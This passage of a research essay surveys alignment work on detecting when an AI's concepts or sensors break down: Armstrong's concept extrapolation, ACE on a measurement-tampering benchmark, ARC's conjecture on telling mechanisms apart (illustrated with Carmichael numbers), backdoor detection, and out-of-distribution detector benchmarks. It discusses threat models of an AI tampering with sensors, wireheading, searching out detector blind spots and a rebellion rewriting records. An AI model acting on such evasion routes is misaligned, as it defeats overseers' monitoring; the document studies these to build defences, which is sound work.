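| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

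ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst combination is within the margin of error, but ACE's second head identified "background" far more cleanly than DivDis's did. Setting the wrong minimum rate lowered the score in the last column by 17 points. Across six other image and text datasets, a minimum of 50% worked best when the true rate was at least 50% and did badly when it was lower.

The most relevant test of ACE uses the vault dataset from the measurement tampering benchmarks of Roger and colleagues. One head should learn whether the measurements indicate that the diamond is safe, and the other whether it is safe. The best method, which looks for traces of tampering with individual measurements, had an AUROC of 0.985, and ACE came within 0.01 of it without using the individual measurements. This is better evidence of selectivity than most AUROCs near 1, because the honest cases in the test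 were harder than the trusted ones, so the detector had to ignore that novelty and still catch the tampering.

However, ACE had considerable help. Tampered cases made up about 10% of its unlabelled data, which matched the minimum that Daniels and colleagues had set. They also built in the fact that nobody in this benchmark tampers when the diamond is safe. An owner worried about the first theft ever has no tampered cases to provide. Armstrong might answer that an AI with a good world model can supply the missing cases itself, since he uses the world model, like unlabelled data, to show which features can occur without each other. The ACE experiments do not test whether an AI can do this.

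Daniels and colleagues name two basic limitations. Heads may learn to disagree about irrelevant features, and choosing the minimum still takes trial and error. They suggest using OOD detection to estimate the mix rate, but add that it would have to avoid flagging cases from new domains where the old pattern still holds. That would require the same kind of selective detector that disagreement was supposed to provide.

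### Is splintering just leaving the training distribution?

Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a variation on out-of-distribution behaviour, so one could object that it is an old problem with a new name. One early critic of Armstrong's idea considered a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs. A white cat is outside its training distribution, but encountering one does not change the classifier's model of the world. The critic would reserve "splintering" for changes that a system makes to its own model. Armstrong saw little need for the distinction, because the same remedies may work for both.

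In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Filan that every case lies on one continuum. A car in a new colour is at the easy end, because it is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes in basic ideas about what exists, where it may be quite unclear what to do. A case's position on this continuum is different from its distance from the training data. The car would be an easy case even if no training picture contained its colour. The theory of relativity, on the other hand, changed what "mass" means even for objects that physicists had been weighing for centuries.

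A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's definitions asked how splintering differs from *underspecification*, the problem that many models fit the same training data equally well. For the classifiers, there seems to be no difference, and Daniels and colleagues use the older term themselves. The programme mainly adds the idea of treating conflict between equally good models as the signal to ask.

### Are the right extensions on the list?

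A detector that looks for disagreement among candidates can miss a breakdown if none of them captures what people meant. Armstrong told Filan that finding the right candidate is harder than choosing it, so most of the problem is already solved if an AI is deciding between making people happy and making videos of happy people.

Even very simple data allow many candidate features. Armstrong described images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones no longer match each other in the unlabelled data. If those data contain many zeros above ones, the top and bottom digits are the useful candidates. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization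 via Diversification* also concludes that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the data distribution. A poorly chosen pool of unlabelled data may therefore leave out the important candidate.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that the list will contain too much. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day. For any concept, one can define an extension that works normally until the chain reaches a certain length and then reverses. If such extensions count, "the diamond is safe" has conflicting extensions every day, and the detector flags everything.

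Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly in this sense, but said that the number of useful extensions does not keep growing. One of his arguments was that odd extensions cancel out. For every extension in which people suddenly stop valuing human life, there is another in which they value it twice as much, and the two average out to the original value. Filan replied that the average of the normal extension and its exact reverse is zero, which would leave the AI indifferent to everything. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, to the fact that no other human value works like this, and to what people would say if asked whether their values should flip with the blockchain.

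These are sensible grounds, but they amount to a prior, a judgement made in advance about which extensions are plausible. The criterion relies on a ranking of candidate extensions instead of a measure of distance between cases. Li and colleagues' argument applies to that ranking too, because we cannot derive it from normal cases.

Developers might write part of the ranking by hand. Armstrong hopes for a formula that identifies *wireheading* without referring to human values. In wireheading, an AI takes control of the measurement of its reward and neglects what the measurement stood for. He put the odds that such a formula exists at 40%. It might rule out "the monitor shows the diamond" from the start.

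### After the disagreement

Armstrong calls having people answer the AI's questions a practical stopgap for current systems that will ultimately not work, though many readers take the programme to depend on it. A person can label a photograph of a cow in the desert, but it is much less clear how an AI would show anyone that two abstract concepts in its world model no longer apply to the same cases. A powerful AI may also be able to predict how people will answer each wording of a question, in which case it would in effect choose its own goal by choosing the wording.

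An alternative is to compromise between the candidates, for instance by maximising the sum of their logarithms. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, a happy person takes 10 units and a video of one takes 1. Maximising the plain total produces 100 videos and no happy people. Maximising log(people) + log(videos) uses half the resources on each, producing 5 happy people and 50 videos, which is wasteful but not a disaster. This works because each further video adds less than the one before. Armstrong admits that this doesn't really work for candidates that are exact opposites, and he describes it as a placeholder for a fuller method.

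### Does a concept have a right extension?

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nothing in how people have used the word "cat" settles whether this animal is a strange cat or a new species.

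Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because people cannot foresee all the doubtful cases. They can make "tall" precise by agreeing on a height, but no such agreement would settle every possible case of "cat". Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, since somebody might find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

Many philosophers reply that words like "gold" refer to natural kinds, whose boundaries scientists discover. If so, an AI that knows enough chemistry could find the right extension without asking anyone. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics but note that classification depends on its purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A chemist can establish that the rebuilt diamond is a diamond, but the heir can accept this and still say that it is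 not her grandmother's.

When it is unclear whether a concept applies to a new case, people may not yet know the answer, or there may be no answer to know. According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann failed to draw this distinction satisfactorily. If the answer is unknown, the AI can investigate or ask an expert. If there is no answer, whoever replies to the AI is deciding whether the concept applies, and someone else could reasonably decide differently.

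Armstrong largely accepts this. He does not believe that human values have a true essence to discover, and says only that some extensions are clearly better than others. He cites the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success. But the people who now judge it a success hold the extended value, and he concedes that what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgement.

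According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can deal with an unforeseen case by deciding it one way or the other, letting the word take on more than one meaning, or coining new terms, as when medicine separated the biological mother from the gestational one. New terms cause little trouble if people only want to describe the world, but they cause more if the old word was part of an AI's goal. Armstrong asks whether people with a form of amnesia that prevents new memories can be truly happy. If someone decides that these people have a separate kind of happiness, an AI instructed to increase happiness becomes free to sacrifice theirs.

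## Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

People can decide whether a rebuilt diamond is still the heir's diamond only if they know that a machine rebuilt it. Similarly, any selective detector needs a test that separates the good mechanism from the bad one and is efficient enough to check the AI's outputs.

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a December 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano conjectured that an efficient algorithm can tell apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms behind the same behaviour. He called this ARC's "plan A", but guessed that there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A true version could be too weak if it defined "distinct" so strictly that tampering didn't qualify.

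### Two kinds of number that pass one test

The hardest case Christiano had found comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. Pick a smaller whole number a, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

Every prime n passes the test for every a. For example, with n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. With n = 15 and the same a, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. Computers can run the test quickly even on enormous numbers, and repeating it with a second random a rules out most of the composite numbers that passed the first time.

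A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by all three primes, and so by 561.

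The textbook section *Primes* presents Korselt's theorem that the Carmichael numbers are exactly the composite numbers n that have no repeated prime factor and for which p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. The divisibility condition alone is not enough. The number 9 meets it, since 2 divides 8, but fails the test because 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 9.

Suppose someone knows only the Fermat test and forms the concept "prime" to explain why some numbers pass. Random checks will almost never show them that a number can pass without being prime. There are only 2,163 Carmichael numbers below 25 billion, according to the glossary entry *Carmichael number*, compared with roughly 1.1 billion primes. According to a textbook footnote reproduced in the blog post *mathematics and engineering*, a very large number picked at random is less likely to be a Carmichael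 number than cosmic radiation is to make the computer miscalculate.

The Fermat test can mislead someone who searches deliberately. Suppose this person wants a prime above 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes. None exists, because x³ + y³ equals (x + y)(x² − xy + y²), but the test will not show this. The first such sum that passes for every a is 1,729, which is 1³ + 12³ and also 7 × 13 × 19, and every later one that passes will also be composite. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to good sensor readings, primes to the cases where all is well, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted readings may find tampering in the same way, especially if the task is hard and tampering is easy.

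One could object that primes and Carmichael numbers pass for the same reason. A prime has no repeated factor, and its only prime factor is itself, so it also satisfies Korselt's condition. At that level of description, there is only one mechanism. Christiano counts two because a prime meets the condition trivially, whereas a Carmichael number needs several favourable coincidences. Filan's problem with chess therefore applies to this example too.

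### How a stronger test exposes 561

The Miller-Rabin test separates primes from composites. If n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x must be 1 or n − 1, give or take a multiple of n. Any other square root of 1 modulo n proves that n is composite.

To look for one, write n − 1 as an odd number times a power of 2. For 561 this gives 560 = 35 × 2⁴. Then raise a to the odd number and keep squaring. With a = 2:

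| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite. The test shows this for all but 10 of the 560 possible values of a. It can also yield factors, as *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025) points out. Since 561 divides 66 × 68 but neither number alone, it must share a factor with each, and the shared factors are 33 and 17.

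Someone who has the weak test does not automatically have the strong one. A standard way of computing 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring passes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the Fermat test already produces the remainder 67, which shows that 561 is composite, and then discards it. Somebody reading every intermediate step would still need to know that 67 matters. The trusted cases contain a clue, because for a prime the remainder just before the first 1 is always n − 1, but a detector would have to pick out this regularity from all the others in the computation.

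Christiano knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one. The stronger tests are also more complex, so an AI in training might learn the Fermat test and never reach them. Until the 1970s, people had the Fermat test but not the stronger ones. He wanted a general procedure that turns the Fermat test into a proper one using a hint shorter than the Fermat test itself, perhaps "randomise these parts". He thought this was most plausible for another strong test, a randomised version of AKS, which replaces the number a with an expression a + X and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ. Finding such a procedure would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

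### What a detector loses without an efficient test

Suppose no efficient test separates breakdowns from benign novelty. A cleverer score can't help, because a score with a threshold is itself a test. To put a number on this, let δ be the largest advantage that any efficient test can have:

share of breakdowns flagged ≤ share of benign cases flagged + δ

If δ is zero, a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of benign cases catches at most 1% of breakdowns, and its AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. If δ is 0.3, the same detector catches at most 31%, and its AUROC is at most 0.8. In both cases, a detector with a low false alarm rate must miss breakdowns, however it computes its score.

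Partial tests are still possible, but they can look more reliable than they are. Dividing by 3, 5 and 7 catches 13 of the 16 Carmichael numbers below 100,000 and wrongly rejects no prime above 7. This works well against numbers that turn up by chance, but anyone who searches for a composite number that passes both this check and the Fermat test will soon find 29,341 (13 × 37 × 61). A planner that tries many actions until one passes a detector can find the detector's errors in the same way.

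If no efficient way of recognising tampering exists, the damage would extend well beyond anomaly detection. Rewarding an AI for honest answers couldn't teach it to recognise tampering. With interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, an analyst could understand every step and still not know which plans involve tampering. Methods in which AIs debate each other, or help people evaluate answers, can't solve the problem either if the best plans come from an opaque predictor. Christiano thinks those methods might at least fail by producing less capable systems, which is safer if developers can coordinate on using them.

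In that case the AI would not be lying, because it could not tell good readings from faked ones either. Some would therefore call this a lack of ability rather than a failure of alignment. Christiano is reluctant to draw that distinction while "knowledge" remains so vague, and it would matter little to the people the AI disempowers.

### Arguments over the conjecture

The main argument for the conjecture is that it would be strange for a hidden structure to affect what a computation does without being detectable. Christiano also could not name a counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell which one was at work on a given input. Primality testing came closest, but good tests exist in that case.

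The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because some computations show that something exists without finding it. The Miller-Rabin test can prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. Christiano's other example is the determinant, a single number computed from a square grid. Suppose each row is a worker, each column is a job, and the grid has a random number wherever the worker can do the job and a zero everywhere else. A nonzero determinant proves that there is a way to give every worker a different job they can do, but it doesn't identify that assignment.

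The lack of counterexamples is not strong evidence for the conjecture either. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it has implications for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and claims that broad are usually false. Kumar's objection about unfalsifiability also applies, since nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms".

Even if the conjecture is true, developers may be unable to find the test. For detection, they need to find it using little more computation than it took to train the AI. Cryptography gives a reason for pessimism. According to the 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the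 finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each structure as it forms. Ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden, but ARC wants methods that work even if it does.

### Three fallbacks

Christiano's post also considers what to do if some mechanisms really are indistinguishable.

Developers could make the sensors harder to fool than the task is to do. They could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find weaknesses, and use other AI systems to defend them. The sensors would only have to leave enough evidence to settle whether a particular set of recordings could be fake, even if they didn't detect a rebellion outright. Operators could reject anything odd that could have been avoided. This approach is weaker if a sensor reading means whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, because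 a successful rebellion can rewrite that data afterwards. Christiano also finds it frightening to depend on a physical balance of power against AIs that would all tamper if they could.

A less demanding plan is to make the sensors so hard to fool that nobody does it by accident. Only a system that is trying to tamper would then succeed, and such a system can presumably tell tampering from honest work. The plan depends largely on that assumption. If a predictor can forecast good readings without distinguishing how they come about, the part of the AI that proposes actions might also find successful plans without distinguishing tampering from honest work. There is also always some chance that the AI will randomly come up with one simple action, building another agent to do the tampering. Christiano doesn't consider this fatal, because the second agent would also have to tamper deliberately.

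The remaining fallback is to check that the AI knows what is going on. Primality may be a special case, because being prime is more like a brute fact than a process with working parts. An AI that understands cameras and thieves as mechanisms might never face the Fermat test's problem. Developers could look for this kind of understanding, or monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening and stop if it becomes too hard. But they would first have to define "knowledge" so that it covers every dangerous case, and Christiano himself describes this option as a vague catch-all.

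I think the first fallback is the most practical, since engineers can start on it without a theory of mechanisms or of knowledge.

### Theory since 2022

Later theoretical work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly addressed the prior question of whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) formalises, as a conjecture about circuits, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

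The circuits are reversible, meaning no two inputs share an output, and have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

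ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking procedure that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit with the property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC thinks the 99% version, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

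*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Using an approximation for very wide networks, it finds that networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. Such networks could serve as the random baseline, as the circuits do in ARC's version. The paper leaves open whether the new conjecture is true.

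A proof of either conjecture would still leave Christiano's question open. It would guarantee that an explanation exists and that a computer can check it, but it would not provide a way to find the explanation or to tell whether the mechanism it describes produced a particular output.

Progress has been firmer on estimating what a network does without running examples through it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method is a form of cumulant propagation, the technique behind ARC's two-sensor construction. For a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error ε, they proved that it takes time proportional to at most n/ε², where n is the network's width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In tests on networks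 with four hidden layers of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging because a catastrophe would be a rare event. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no good and bad mechanisms to tell apart.

Theoretical work on backdoors is closer to the detection problem. An attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a secret trigger, and a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. According to the research notes *MAD Agenda*, ARC showed that a defender can win for decision trees and for classes of function with low VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class can fit. Large neural networks are far more flexible. The notes suggest letting the defender see the attacker's computation, which would be analogous to watching a model train.

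In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but sees a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. The Fermat test is an uncomfortable precedent, since people found it centuries before they found an efficient test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers.

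ARC has also changed its view of what needs explaining. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher, Christiano says that ARC once expected to accept some facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. The worry was that "the model tells the truth" might also be accepted this way, which would leave deception unexamined. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside data as given. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for an explanation of roughly the same size, built up during training. Another ARC researcher, replying to Matolcsi, still listed false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that seemed most important.

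Nobody has proved or refuted the distinguishability conjecture itself. It still has no agreed formal statement.

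## Whether image detectors respond to new meaning or to new appearance

Nobody can yet test the distinguishability conjecture, but researchers can test whether existing detectors are selective. Images suit this well because an experimenter can change a picture's subject and style independently. A selective detector would flag a photograph of a toothbrush if the network has no class for toothbrushes, but let through a sketch of an ostrich that the network still recognises.

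### How early benchmarks mixed meaning and style

Many early benchmarks changed meaning and appearance at the same time. A typical one trained a network on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and then tested whether a detector could spot colour photographs of objects or places. Detectors scored close to 1 on these tests.

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built a score from the averages and spreads of the values in a network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style and carry almost no information about its subject. With MNIST as the normal data, this score had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all six sets of novel images. A detector could therefore pass this classic test without any information about digits.

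Researchers had also disagreed about how detectors should treat images of known classes in a new style. Some benchmarks left these images out, while a 2020 method called Generalized ODIN was tested on its ability to flag all of them. Yang, Zhou and Liu objected that a good classifier should handle such images. In their *full-spectrum detection*, every image of a known class counts as normal, however its appearance has changed.

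They built three benchmarks using this rule. The last three columns of the table below give each detector's AUROC on the new classes that look most like the normal data.

| Benchmark and training data | Known classes, new appearance | Similar-looking new classes | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS: MNIST | Postal digits, house numbers | Letters, clothing | 0.361 | 0.698 | 0.885 |
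| OBJECTS: CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images, ImageNet photographs | Other everyday objects and animals | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| COVID: chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | 0.217 | 0.800 | 0.972 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked normal images as more novel than the images it was meant to detect. For detecting letters, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.888 when only MNIST digits counted as normal, and 0.325 when postal digits and house numbers also did. About 78% of the normal images in the second test were in a new style. If nothing else changed, the AUROC for those images alone was about 0.17, so the detector ranked a digit in a new style as more novel than a letter about 83% of the time.

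SEM, the method that Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed, tries to cancel out the style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x is the network's final features, which reflect both meaning and style, and xₙ is the style statistics from the first layer. The method fits a probability model to each using the training images. If meaning and style are independent, p(x) is the probability of the meaning times the probability of the style, so the subtraction leaves only the term for meaning. The detector flags images with a low score.

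This worked well on images that resembled the training data. But if an image has a bizarre style, p(xₙ) is tiny, and subtracting its logarithm raises the score towards normal. That may be why SEM scored only 0.525 at distinguishing chest X-rays from CIFAR-10's colour pictures of animals and vehicles, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.771.

### New classes in a familiar style

The novel images in these benchmarks still differed from the training images in style as well as meaning. ImageNet-OOD, the collection that Yang and colleagues (a different group) published in 2023, removes most of the difference in style. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes were drawn, so people gathered both in the same way. The work lay in making sure that the new classes really were new. Yang and colleagues removed:

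- the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream";
- everything filed under "organism", because the hierarchy is unreliable there and does not, for example, link "herbivore" to cattle;
- classes that a broad reading of a known class might cover;
- classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

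After the first two steps, 5,074 candidate classes remained, too many to compare with every known class. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each candidate only with its closest relatives in the hierarchy, which still meant 13,831 pairs. About 26 hours of selection and review by hand left 31,807 images in 637 classes, including toothbrushes, chandeliers and sushi.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, all trained on the standard ImageNet classes. To test changes of style, they used corrupted photographs, sketches, and "renditions" such as cartoons, origami and tattoos, all of known classes. The table shows the AUROC for five of the detectors. The novel images always come from ImageNet-OOD, and each column uses a different set of normal images. The energy score adds up the network's evidence for all the known classes. ViM combines that evidence with a measure of how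 far the features fall outside their usual directions, and nearest neighbour measures the distance to similar training images.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
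| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 on renditions and sketches, which means they usually rated a sketch of something the network had been trained to recognise as more anomalous than a photograph of something absent from its training data.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' errors, because the networks misclassify many sketches and cartoons, and rejecting a misclassified image is not a mistake. But the detectors also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly, and these rejections are false alarms. Among correctly classified images, with the threshold set to reject 75% of images from new classes, the maximum softmax probability rejected 18% of ordinary photographs, 42% of renditions and 54% of corrupted photographs. For ViM, the figures were 22%, 69% and 85%.

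Yang and colleagues tested whether renditions, such as cartoons, are easier to detect than new classes, such as toothbrushes, only because they are further from the training data. They grouped both kinds of image by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a separate network trained on other images without labels. At the same distance, ViM, the energy score and ReAct (a detector that caps unusually strong activations) still picked out renditions more easily than new classes. For the maximum softmax probability, the difference was not statistically significant.

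Yang and colleagues show the effect with one photograph of an ostrich. At first, the network labeled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and the detectors ranked it as more normal than 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in, the network gave the same label with 98% confidence, but the picture ranked as more normal than only 83.7% of the novel images on the energy score, 61.6% on ViM and 61.4% on ReAct. On the maximum softmax probability, it still ranked above 95.3%.

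They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't been trained on any data, so no image should be familiar or novel to it, and every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was about 0.5, which is some evidence that the collection has no telltale style. But the detectors treated blurred images as novel, and noisy images and renditions as normal, so some of their response to style must come from the scoring formula and the network's architecture. These can't fully explain the main results, because with trained networks the detectors treated renditions as novel instead of normal.

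Much of the apparent progress in detection also disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. On an older dataset of new classes, a newer detector called ASH-B beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind, and no detector was ahead by as much as one point.

### Detecting new classes or detecting wrong answers

Full-spectrum detection counts a sketch as normal even if the classifier mistakes it for something else. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that no rule about style can be right for every classifier. They therefore favour failure detection, where a detector should reject an input exactly when the classifier in use gets it wrong. The detector should always reject images of new classes, since the classifier has no correct label for them, but it should reject an image of a known class in a new style only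 if the classifier mislabels it.

The figures for renditions show why the classifier matters. In the table, 95% of ordinary photographs pass the threshold on the maximum softmax probability.

| Classifier | Renditions classified correctly | Renditions let through |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP with a large transformer | 87.7% | 96.1% |

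With the first classifier, accepting every rendition would let through wrong answers on nearly two-thirds of them, while rejecting them all would discard correct answers on more than a third. The third classifier labels most renditions correctly, and a detector based on its confidence no longer rates them as more unusual than photographs. Broad pretraining seems to have removed most of the false alarms from this kind of novelty, which is encouraging. But this doesn't show that the detector catches the 12% of renditions that the classifier gets wrong.

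This target is closer to a breakdown of the correspondence than "new class" is, but ordinary mistakes on familiar photographs also count as failures. Every test image has an agreed label, so these tests include no case like the rebuilt diamond.

The best detector also depends on what it is meant to detect. Averly and Chao compared five detectors and found that none was clearly best on new classes. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the five, did best with every classifier on photographs of known classes that the classifier got wrong. It also generally did best on images in a new style. Yang and colleagues likewise found that it outperformed the other eight detectors in all five of their failure-detection tests.

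Training a classifier pushes up the probability of the right label, so a low top probability is a fairly direct sign of a likely mistake. Many newer detection scores instead measure how strongly an image resembles any known class. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image logits of 12 and 12. A detector that uses the largest logit accepts the image because it strongly resembles both classes, but the top probability is only 50%, so the label is a guess. With logits of 6 and 0, the largest logit is half as big, but the top probability is 99.8%.

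An image with logits of 12 and 12 probably belongs to a known class, so accepting it is right if the aim is to find new classes but risky if the aim is to find mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit was slightly better than the maximum softmax probability at finding new classes overall, but no better at separating them from correctly classified photographs (0.863 against 0.869). Its advantage came from accepting more of the known-class photographs that the network had mislabelled.

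Confidence scores can reveal a classifier's mistakes only when it makes them with low confidence. ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes that researchers chose because a classifier had mislabeled them with high confidence. Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 got every one wrong, and a detector based on maximum softmax probability failed to flag 81.5% of them.

### Whether a cat is new to a classifier of dogs and vehicles

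Detectors could also be missing new classes because those classes fit categories the classifier has already learned, as with the cat shown to a classifier that has in effect learned "animals" and "vehicles". *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this ambiguity and proves that some new classes are undetectable under its definition.

They represent each known class i by its average feature list μᵢ. The *semantic space* consists of all the directions in which these averages differ:

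S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

Everything outside S is the *covariate space*. With only two classes, S is the line from the average dog to the average vehicle. A cat is new in meaning only if it falls elsewhere on that line. If it falls where dogs do, all its other differences from dogs count as appearance.

The theorem covers a linear classifier, with equally common classes that are each spread around their average in the same bell-shaped way. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

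1. Take a direction j in the covariate space. All known classes have the same average in that direction, so the feature xⱼ carries no information about the label.
2. The training gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects that feature to class i, then reduces to Cov(pᵢ, xⱼ) + λWᵢⱼ. Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and λ is the strength of the usual penalty on large weights.
3. Long and colleagues assume that the covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight. Each training step therefore shrinks the weight towards zero.
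4. Once those weights are zero, two classes that differ only in the covariate space produce exactly the same distribution of outputs. No detector that uses the outputs can separate them.

They tested the idea on a real, nonlinear network using the dog breeds in ImageNet. They trained one version to classify 100 breeds separately and another to classify the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Ten detectors then used each network to distinguish photographs of those breeds from photographs of 26 new ones. With separate classes, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.75. With a single class, the same detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The second network still worked for detecting new kinds of object, with AUROCs of up to 0.82.

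This is strong evidence that the training labels determine what a detector treats as new, although the proof covers only an idealised case. Two of the ten detectors use internal features instead of outputs, and they also failed, which fits the argument that classifiers often lack the information needed to detect novelty.

Long and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should include only new classes that differ within the semantic space. That would test detectors more fairly, but it wouldn't help a user who cares about something the labels left out. If a kennel club buys the single-class network and wants it to flag new breeds, the undetected beagle is a missed case, regardless of how the benchmark classifies it.

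*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the terms differently. It treats semantic shift as a change in the coarse, low-frequency content of images, and covariate shift as a change in fine detail that leaves the distribution of coarse content the same. By that definition, the bluer lamps in the vault would probably cause a semantic shift because they tint every picture, even though the diamond is as safe as before.

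### Degrees of novelty

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that novelty has no sharp boundary. They compare it to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks would count an "African bush elephant" as novel to a classifier that knows the "African elephant". The researchers suggest measuring how far each image has shifted instead of sorting images into familiar and novel.

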